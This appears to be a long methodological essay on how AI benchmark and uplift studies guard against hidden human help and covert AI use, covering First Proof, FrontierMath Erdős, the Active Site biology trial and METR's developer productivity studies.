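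**Correcting the average** gives the right answer in this example without researchers having to decide who cheated. However, they need good estimates of how common AI use was and how well AI users score. The method also can't correct a ranking, which still requires retesting the top scorers. It is the best choice for a mean, with the other two results reported alongside it as a check.

Organisers can turn this into a few rules:

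1. Before collecting data, write down which signs count and what will happen to people who show them.
2. Test the detection method on people whose AI use is known, and on the same task.
3. Don't let the people who decide on flags see the scores, and never treat a high score as a sign of AI use.
4. Exclude an individual only on direct evidence, such as a chatbot on a screen recording or a confession. Use weaker signs only to estimate prevalence.
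5. Calculate the mean with everyone, without the flagged people, and with the correction.
6. Show people the evidence and let them reply before refusing to pay them.

### Consent and false accusations

Before they start, participants should know what the organisers will record, who will see it and what could happen if the record looks suspicious. Xu and Malkin's consent form listed typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, and they paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only how text was entered, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. This protects privacy but loses some of the best evidence. Xu and Malkin could see the words "Ask ChatGPT" only because they had saved the pasted text. A reasonable compromise is to save what people paste into the answer box, say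 so in the consent form, and record nothing outside the test page. Organisers also need permission before sending answers to an outside detection service.

*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found that excluding suspected AI answers raised questions about pay and deception, and called for explicit procedures. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of researchers who had seen suspected AI answers rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers, mostly after noticing signs such as style and speed. A worker whose submission is rejected can lose later work as well as the fee, because many researchers, including Xu and Malkin, admit only people with approval rates above 98%.

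The risk of a false accusation is greatest when AI use is rare. If only 2 of the 200 people in the invented study had used AI, the same detector would flag about 2 AI users and 10 honest people. An accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about five times out of six.

People who write in a second language are at particular risk, because they have good reason to polish their English with AI and detectors often flag the result. Apparent bots can also be human. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes a researcher named Litman, who traced what looked like bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. These people may still have broken other rules.

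## Keeping human help out of the AI entry

Keeping human help out of an AI entry mostly means supervising the developers. Once they have read the problems, they can help their system in ways that look like mathematics, editing, or routine operation of the program. A rule that simply bans "human input" leaves room to dispute whether many of these count.

### How people help

Human help can first enter through the wording of the problem. A person who restates a question may clear up an ambiguity or put the question in the language of the field where the answer lies. The mathematicians behind First Proof, the test that OpenAI entered in February 2026, tried to make such help unnecessary. They kept only questions that a model could put into its own words after reading a one-page statement (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

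Even a very short hint about strategy can make a problem much easier. One problem in First Proof's second batch concerned maps of a triangulated strip into three-dimensional space. Richard Schwartz adapted it from a question about paper Möbius bands that had taken him about four years, off and on, to solve. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes his estimate that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could do the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Telling the AI to "think of Möbius bands" would have removed much of the difficulty.

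A hint can also be as long as a whole proof. Before writing *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), one of its authors had proved the main theorem. Given only the problem statement, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof. AI did help the authors find a much shorter proof, but they gave it the existing proof to start from, ran the prompt several times and inspected the answers.

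Deciding when to retry takes judgment too. Someone who restarts a run with an approach that looked promising last time, as OpenAI's staff did in February, is doing part of the research. Choosing among finished answers can matter even more, especially when there are many.

Passing expert criticism on to an AI system shows it where to look for its mistakes. OpenAI said it did this to make the reasoning easier to verify. But referees in First Proof's second batch found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, so an unclear step that an expert asks a model to expand may be where the proof has a gap. The request then gives the model a second chance to fill it.

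Editing ranges from correcting a typing error to repairing an argument. In the second batch, the organisers tried to fix small formatting errors that stopped documents from compiling, which did not affect the mathematics. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two others received a solution that might have worked after substantial human effort. If the teams had been allowed to repair those two solutions before submitting, the combined total might have risen to nine.

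People can also change the model or its *harness*, the software that feeds it problems, runs its tools and collects its answers. OpenAI's February entry used a model that was still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the model solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. The training may have been unrelated to the problems, but each new version gave the staff another chance to try them. Tuning a harness before the problems arrive is ordinary preparation. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that a team from ETH Zurich asked mathematicians for practice problems before the second batch and received 30 within days.

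A system with web access can get human help that nobody on its team intended. If problems are public for a week, people will discuss them online, and a search late in the week may find their ideas. Older papers differ because nobody wrote them to help the entry and human mathematicians read them too, but they can still supply most of a solution. Three systems solved Schwartz's problem by adapting the proof in his earlier paper, and several solutions copied its phrasing, in places line by line, without citing it.

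### First Proof without supervision

The first batch of First Proof tested what AI systems could do in research mathematics "without an expert in the loop". In their own preliminary tests, the organisers gave public models one chance at each question and chose not to follow up or try again, although they expected this to produce better answers. They then invited anyone to try the ten problems with any system, and wrote that participants should "ideally" share a complete transcript.

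The best public models proved two of the ten problems in the organisers' tests, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outside groups that linked several models together added only one more, but Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. The results alone don't show whether this was due to better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

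OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, but not enough to show how much its staff contributed. Lee was particularly pleased with the solutions to problems 4 and 6 because many of the staff knew those fields. That knowledge would also help staff recognise a promising attempt or suggest what to retry, so a full record would be most useful for these two problems. OpenAI published an appendix of prompts, but described them as examples that "aim to simulate" its manual interactions with the models.

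Other entries were clearly joint work. Scientific American reported that several seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) prints excerpts from one such effort, with notes marking where the strategy changed. A person named Joe spent about 48 hours directing two copies of Claude and a third AI system that checked their work. The excerpts show some of what Joe did, which readers can't see for most entries.

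Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* says the organisers found it hard in some cases to tell what AI had done autonomously from what mathematicians had guided or coaxed out of it. They decided that they had to run the tests themselves to be certain about prompts and human interaction.

### The organisers take over

For the second batch, each team handed over a complete program, which could be a single prompt or an elaborate harness. It had to use models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026. The organisers started a new rented cloud machine for each system and copied over the program and a file with the ten problems. They let the program run for up to 24 hours, collected the answers and logs, and shut the machine down. The network settings blocked incoming connections from everyone except the operator, so a team could not log in and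 steer its system. Each system had one attempt at each problem.

The organisers then replaced the systems' names with those of random animals. Two or three specialists, from a group of thirty, graded each solution without seeing which system had written it. This kept the specialists from favouring a system, but it did not guard against human help. The organisers also published the logs and the harnesses' code so that outsiders could look for signs of such help.

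Abouzaid and colleagues describe autonomy in this batch as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. "Near" seems right, because the machines could still fetch papers and send requests to the companies' models, and the organisers couldn't see what happened on the companies' servers. To cheat through its servers, a company would have had to spot the problems among its incoming requests and slip human work into the replies within a day. That is possible in principle, but much harder than typing a hint.

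The ETH team's harness, ProofCouncil, came first with six problems solved, according to Castelvecchi. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles came second, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with no harness and a system from Princeton. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the combined total of seven isn't a 70% score for any one system, because it counts every problem that any system solved. Because ProofCouncil had a single attempt, a technical failure left it without an answer to one problem, so its six passes came from nine submissions.

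First Proof (2026) ran the third batch between 2 and 5 October with five systems, again allowing 24 hours each and no human input. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had one attempt per question, and about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct answers:

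| System | Main model or models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, no harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Because scores could be negative, submitting nothing could be better than submitting a wrong proof. Siege withheld five answers and submitted five, three of which were correct. In February, OpenAI's staff had judged which attempts were worth presenting, but the October rules required the software to make that judgment.

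GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search. They could find older papers, but the problems were not yet public, so there should have been no online discussion of them. Keeping the problems private until the run ends is therefore a good defence against indirect help, even when the systems can search.

### Why the scores don't measure the help

Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight problems in February, and the best system solved six in June, but too much else changed to treat the difference as the effect of human help. The companies used unreleased models in February, while every system in June used public ones. The longest human proofs grew from about five pages to eight. The February count came from informal discussion and included partial solutions, while referees determined the June count. The organisers had also tried the June problems on several strong models beforehand,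 and those models had solved none of the final ten.

Scores can change a lot even when the rule on human help stays the same. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly in October than in June. Better models are the most likely reason, but the problems and the scoring also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate. Reports also differ on the size of the rise. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October would imply seven in June, but Castelvecchi reported six at the time.

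Measuring the effect of human help would take a different experiment. Researchers could freeze one system and give two copies of it the same unpublished problems, with the same budget and number of attempts, while a mathematician helps only one copy. If the mathematician could only give hints, the difference between the two scores would measure the effect of hints. A second experiment could test the effect of having the mathematician choose among answers. These experiments would need many more than ten problems, because a score of five out of ten has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a few good hints.

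### Open problems under fixed conditions

Most evidence about AI in mathematics comes from announcements, which usually disclose less than OpenAI did in February. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, observes that researchers have mostly not gathered this evidence "under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw four shortcomings from Tao's essay and add a fifth:

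1. Developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
3. They don't publish the prompts and exchanges, so human insight may have steered the search.
4. Readers often can't tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.
5. Nobody systematically tests different models on the same problems.

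OpenAI's October 2026 release shows that a developer can fix one of these and leave another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company presented full or partial results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. Because OpenAI gave the total, readers can work out a success rate of about 9%. But it published the prompts for only ten of the results, so readers can't check what people typed for the rest. Many of the proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which confirms that a theorem is true but doesn't show who had the idea.

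Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to fix these conditions in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They cover 65 of the site's problems, selected for their interest and apparent difficulty. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove it in Lean.

The design prevents most kinds of human help. Each model gets the same Lean statement, so nobody rewords the problem for it. It works inside a published harness with no network access, using software tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program checks the proof, compares its statement with the original and rejects any extra assumptions. The program accepts or rejects the proof as it stands, so no expert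 has to comment on a draft or choose the best version.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI kept to the spending limit even when that lowered the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness had metered Astra's spending at a cheaper model's prices. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, they found that one of Astra's successes had cost $405 and removed it from the score.

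Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the official score at 3% and lists the results of further attempts, made with larger budgets and varied settings, in a separate table. These attempts brought the number of conjectures Astra had solved at least once to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. In these attempts, Astra solved two of the five in only one try out of three. If a developer had announced only the successful tries, its claims about the proofs would have been true, but readers would not have known how often the model failed.

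By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) distinguishes between solutions from official runs, solutions from Epoch AI's own extra attempts and solutions from outsiders. To account for published proofs, Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

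The drawback of this control is that the test measures skill in Lean as well as in mathematics. An OpenAI model's proof of another Erdős result was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. A low score on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability. First Proof's referees can read ordinary proofs, but its organisers must find new referees and new problems for every batch.

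### Three safeguards

Organisers can run the system themselves, send an observer to watch the developer run it, or ask the developer to publish full transcripts. The table shows how well each safeguard deals with the different kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Organiser runs the system | Observer watches | Developer publishes transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, hints and expert criticism | Prevented | Visible if typed in front of the observer | Visible if the transcript is complete |
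| Retrying | Prevented, apart from retries built into the harness | Visible on the machines being watched | Hidden if the developer leaves out failed runs |
| Choosing among answers | Prevented | Visible if the observer collects every answer | Hidden if the developer leaves out rejected answers |
| Editing | Prevented | Visible if the observer takes the answers directly | Visible if readers can compare the raw output with the submission |
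| Changing the harness or model | Prevented for the harness, but not for a model on the company's servers | Hidden unless the observer can check version records | Hidden unless the logs record versions |
| Human answers found online | Prevented only if the problems are secret or the network is off | Visible if the observer can see the pages opened | Visible if the logs list the pages opened |

The best protection is for the testers to run the system themselves, and this needn't cost much. In October, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Finding thirty expert referees is probably harder, but a test that uses ordinary written proofs needs them whoever runs the system. The main requirement is that the developer hand over a system that runs unattended. This excludes systems that need an engineer's help while running, which is reasonable if the claim is about what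 the system does alone.

An observer is useful when a developer won't let a system run outside its own offices. The observer should bring the problems, so that nobody at the company sees them early, and should take away every answer at the deadline. A 24-hour run would need several observers working in shifts, and they would have to know enough to tell a real crash from a restart used to help the system. Even then, they can watch only one room, and staff elsewhere could access the same servers unobserved. An observer's report is more credible if the company also hands over its server logs.

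Transcripts are the cheapest safeguard and the weakest, because they depend on the developer's honesty. But if people did help, a transcript shows what they did. For a smaller set of problems in June, First Proof let the public run their own systems and did not try to verify autonomy. It asked for complete transcripts "fully specifying the details of human involvement" and a record of the computing resources used. Companies may not want to publish a model's reasoning, but they could publish everything their staff typed, with times, and the number of runs on each problem. This would reveal little about how the model works.

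Any claim that a system worked alone should be based on a test that the organisers ran, with the logs published afterwards, as First Proof has done since its second batch. An observed run with server logs is an acceptable substitute. A developer's transcript alone is enough to support a claim about what people and AI did together.

### Unreleased models

First Proof's rules excluded some of the strongest systems in June because they weren't public. These included Google's Aletheia, which is built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". His objection has some force because, as Scientific American noted in June, the companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public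 models in February. A test of public models may therefore be a poor measure of what the companies already have.

But First Proof excluded unreleased models mainly because it wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. Organisers can run a test themselves and still include unreleased models. The version of GPT-6 Astra in FrontierMath Erdős was unreleased, and Epoch AI ran it in its own harness under the same limits as four other models. OpenAI only had to give Epoch AI access to the model, not hand it over. Outsiders can't repeat such a test until the model comes out, and the organisers have to trust that the company is serving the model it named. These are smaller problems than not knowing whether a mathematician supplied the key idea.

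The wait for public models is also getting short. Four months after the second batch, First Proof was able to run its own test of GPT-6 Astra. Until a company allows a controlled test, it is fair to read a public model's score as a minimum for what the company's best system can do, and the company's own figure for an internal model as the score of a system that had an unknown amount of human help.

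### Measuring teamwork openly

Some mathematicians would say that removing human help is misguided. Researchers who use AI talk to it, correct it and choose among its suggestions, so a score earned without any human replies describes a way of working that few of them would choose. First Proof's founders partly agree. One of their main goals is to understand the role AI could play in the work of professional mathematicians.

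Human-AI teamwork is worth measuring, provided the result is labelled as teamwork and the report specifies who did what. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) has a section describing the human interventions at each stage. The authors wrote the first prompt, and the AI agent then produced its theorems with no further human input. When they had the agent translate the results into Lean, they selected the final theorems, checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims and reorganised the code. They also had the idea of looking for an explicit counterexample. The agent found one 128 bits long on its first turn, and the authors kept asking for smaller ones until it reached ten bits.

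A label doesn't show how much each partner contributed. If a mathematician and a model solve six problems together, the mathematician might have solved five alone, or the model might have. To find out, researchers would need results for the model alone and for comparable mathematicians without AI, on the same problems and in the same amount of time. They would also need to report the helpers' expertise. OpenAI's staff included people who knew the fields of several First Proof problems, and a team without that knowledge might have got much less from the same model.

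## Uplift trials and the control group without AI

The control group in an uplift trial has to work without AI for the whole trial, which may last an hour at a screen or two months in a laboratory. Some of the people researchers most want to study now refuse to take part.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no hands-on biology experience. Hong and colleagues gave them five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions.

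Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. They came to the laboratory five days a week for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

Participants went online only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the study provided. For the control group, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked messaging and email so nobody could ask a friend for help. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and monitoring software recorded their use of programs and websites.

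The rules also banned studying the tasks at home, but a firewall could not enforce that. Participants spent at most 20 hours a week in the laboratory, and the control group may have become more tempted to cheat outside it. Between the second and eighth weeks, that group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI. Participants submitted samples under coded identities to two couriers who took no part in the assessment, and the staff tested samples from both groups together. This kept the assessors' expectations from affecting the results, but it didn't stop participants in the control group from using AI, and participants knew which group they were in.

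The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed all three.

| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 |
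| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

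### A worst case for the control group

Participants answered a survey about whether they had used AI when they finished or left the study. In the control group, 65 people said they had never used it, two said once, and two said occasionally. The other seven had withdrawn or lost contact and did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the trial's conclusions.

The survey can't show how many people lied, but a simple calculation can put a limit on how much covert use could have mattered. The table gives three hypothetical cases. The last column gives the P value, which is how often chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the P value is below 0.05.

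| Case | Control group | AI group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.76 |
| Hypothetical: all four admitted users were among the five successes, and the researchers exclude them | 1 of 72 (1.4%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.20 |
| Hypothetical: the same four stay in the group but would have failed without AI | 1 of 76 (1.3%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.19 |
| Hypothetical: all five successes depended on covert AI use | 0 of 76 (0%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.06 |

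In the first hypothetical case, the AI group's success rate is nearly four times the control group's, instead of slightly lower. This case is very unlikely, because if AI use had nothing to do with success, the chance that all four admitted users were among the five successes would be about one in 250,000. The chance would be higher if AI had helped them, but two of the four said they had used it only once in eight weeks.

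The last case covers people who lied about using AI as well as those who confessed. Even if every success in the control group had depended on secret AI use, the AI group's lead would not be statistically significant. Contamination of the control group therefore can't explain why the trial found no significant effect on its main measure. The bigger problem was that so few people finished, when the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

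The cell culture result, by contrast, was close to the significance threshold, with a P value of 0.059. If just one of the 42 successful control participants had depended on covert AI use at home, the corrected P value would be about 0.04, which is significant. This is a good reason to report the estimated effect and its margin of error instead of relying on the threshold.

Strict separation is expensive, though less than one might expect. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The same article gives estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The organiser considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

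### A fourfold gain on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, had much looser controls and found a much larger effect. Its participants were also beginners in biology, but they worked on computers instead of in a laboratory. Across eight sets of questions and problems, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

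Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked on longer problems, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks.

The control condition banned all language models. The study's platform gave participants access to several models and logged every request, so the researchers could see whether anyone used them during a task in the control condition. The log couldn't show whether someone had opened ChatGPT in another browser window or on a phone. *LLM Novice Uplift* acknowledges that its researchers cannot rule out such use. They considered it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were in-person staff who earned an hourly wage and no bonus.

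Hourly staff may still want to save effort, and with only ten people doing the written tasks, one habitual cheat would have been a tenth of the group. Alternating between conditions allows people to be compared with themselves, but what someone learns from AI about how to approach one virology question can carry over to the next question they answer without it.

Both problems would make the measured gain too small. If 5% of the control answers had secretly come from AI and were as accurate as the answers in the AI condition, the true gain would be about fivefold instead of the measured 4.16-fold. The weak separation therefore makes the size of the gain uncertain but gives little reason to doubt that AI helped.

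### Why the two studies disagree

Contamination probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because it should have made the effect smaller in the study with looser controls, and that study found the larger effect. Better AI isn't a likely explanation either, because both studies took place around mid-2025 and offered many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

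The difference in tasks is a better explanation. On a computer, the model's answer can be the finished work. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them, so many participants could have improved their scores just by copying the model's answers. In the laboratory, participants with good advice still had to keep cells alive and free of microbes. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because video shows how to handle equipment.

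AI's usefulness also varied between laboratory tasks. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where AI seemed to help most. For molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

The studies also measured success differently. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, participants could get credit for each correct answer. Active Site's main measure required success on three difficult tasks, so completing only two earned no credit. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached 21 of them. AI may therefore have helped people make progress without helping many of them finish.

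Separation might still explain part of the difference, because Active Site's rules restricted the AI group too. That group could use the study's AI only during sessions and was not supposed to study at home. A beginner outside the study could spend every evening asking a chatbot what went wrong that day. The rules kept the comparison clean, but they may have made AI less useful than it would be in ordinary life.

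A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that AI might help more with a simpler laboratory task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them work. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

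A gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so it is hard to say what anyone could have done with AI or the internet alone. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after second attempts, but it describes only one additional success in the control group, which would make two. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a lesson in how to run such studies. They recommend watching closely where people get stuck, which a small study can do well even when it can't measure an average effect.

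### Advice from people who run these studies

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 researchers in July and August 2025. The researchers had worked on studies ranging from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, most often in biology. They recommended many of the measures that Active Site used, such as restricted laptops and blocked websites. Two of Paskov's co-authors also worked on the Active Site trial, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the measures work.

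Spillover, in which the control group gets AI's help indirectly, is most likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people share what they know. Blocking chatbots does not prevent it. The interviewees suggested scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting them from different places, so that their members are less likely to meet.

Active Site gave its groups separate spaces and blocked messaging, but it recruited partly through local universities, so two classmates could have ended up in different groups and discussed the tasks outside the study. Questions about a participant's own AI use would not reveal this, so organisers should also ask whether participants discussed the tasks with anyone in the other group.

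Another suggestion was an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. The promise of no penalty is most credible if the organisers have already paid everyone. Excluding people can unbalance the groups, so it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, as Active Site did, and use the admissions to estimate how much covert AI use reduced the measured effect.

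The interviewees also wanted incentives to follow the rules, as well as monitoring. This is difficult in studies of misuse. Someone trying to make a weapon would be highly motivated, so researchers may want to reward success, but the same reward gives the control group a reason to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift* avoided this problem by paying no bonus, so its participants may have tried less hard than a real attacker would.

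Realism similarly conflicts with experimental control. A study that lasts for months and lets people work as they normally do is more informative about ordinary life than a supervised afternoon, but it gives them more opportunities to use AI secretly or share what they learned from it. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, which seems right given how much the two biology studies differ.

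### How METR checked its first developer study

METR's studies of software developers took place in people's ordinary work, where it is much harder to separate work done with AI from work done without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. The developers listed the tasks themselves, and a random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

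When AI was banned, developers could not use chatbots or code completion based on language models. They could still use search engines, including ones that use AI internally. Developers usually recorded their screens while they worked, and the researchers used these recordings to check compliance. They labelled 143 hours by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, covering 29% of the total working time. The recordings also showed how developers spent their time.

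Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Covert AI use on tasks where it was banned would normally have made the two sets of tasks more alike and hidden some of this slowdown. It could have exaggerated the slowdown only if developers broke the rule mainly on tasks where AI saved time. Screen recordings could reveal such selective cheating, but not if it happened on a phone.

The developers had a motive to cheat because they didn't know AI was slowing them down. Before the study they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Researchers therefore can't assume that people will follow a ban on AI just because it wouldn't help them. They also can't replace a control group by asking people how much time AI saves.

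### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported these estimates alongside the earlier result. A negative number means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

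| Study | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the improvement, and the missing people and tasks probably make the estimates of time saved too low.

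One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out a few such tasks can considerably lower the average saving a study measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI shortens nine of them by 10% and the tenth from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits all ten, the average saving is 28%, calculated from the logarithms of the times as in METR's first study. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is 10%.

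People can also drop tasks after learning whether they can use AI, as some of METR's developers did when they couldn't use it. If they abandoned the slow tasks, the tasks left in the no-AI condition would be the quicker ones, and AI would appear to save less time than it did. Checking screen recordings cannot fix this, because an unfinished task has no completion time to correct.

Some measurements were unreliable even when developers followed the rules. Those who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, and they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, such as code with more documentation, which a comparison of working times alone would miss.

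### How stricter separation can make selection worse

Supervision reduces covert AI use, but it also discourages people who rely on AI from joining a study. In an invented example, 100 professionals are considering joining a study. Half are heavy AI users who gain 40 points on a test by using it, and half are light users who gain 10, so the average gain is 25 points. With loose rules, most join, but 15% of the control group secretly use AI. Strict rules prevent this, but most of the heavy users stay away.

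| | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who join | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Light users who join | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| True average gain among those who join | 23.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Control group secretly using AI | 15% | 0% |
| Measured gain | 19.8 points | 15.5 points |

The strict study correctly measures the effect on its own participants, but its estimate is further than the loose study's from the average for all 100 professionals. The loose study's estimate is also easier to correct. If the researchers know that 15% of the control group used AI, they can adjust the estimate from 19.8 points to 23.3, assuming that heavy and light users cheated equally often. The strict study has no data on the heavy users who stayed away, so researchers can't estimate from its results how much those users would have gained.

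The strict ban on AI in the Active Site trial's control group doesn't seem to have made people more likely to leave. In that group, 12 people left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 in the AI group. The participants were learning skills they had never practised, so the ban didn't take away their usual way of working, whereas METR's developers had to give up tools they used every day on projects they cared about.

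Organisers can limit the damage by explaining the rules before they assign anyone to a group. Active Site accepted only people who agreed to random assignment. People who refuse at that stage make the sample less representative, but the two groups remain comparable. If people leave because they were assigned to the control group, the groups become less comparable. Organisers should therefore count people who refuse before assignment separately from those who leave because of it.

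For beginners learning dangerous skills, strict separation is worth the effort, because a false finding of little uplift could be harmful and few beginners depend on AI for laboratory work. For professionals, a shorter study with good pay is more realistic than asking them to give up AI for months. Even then, the result may apply only to professionals who are still willing to work without AI.

### METR's new designs

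Besides shorter, better-paid experiments, METR has proposed several ways to reduce these problems, each with a drawback. Giving every developer a fixed task would stop them from withholding the work that AI does best, but the task might not resemble what they normally do. It also wouldn't bring back developers who refuse to work without AI.

METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, since they would risk losing AI for the whole study. The results would also be less precise, because the study would compare different people instead of tasks done by the same person. As in the invented example, separating the conditions more cleanly can make the group less representative.

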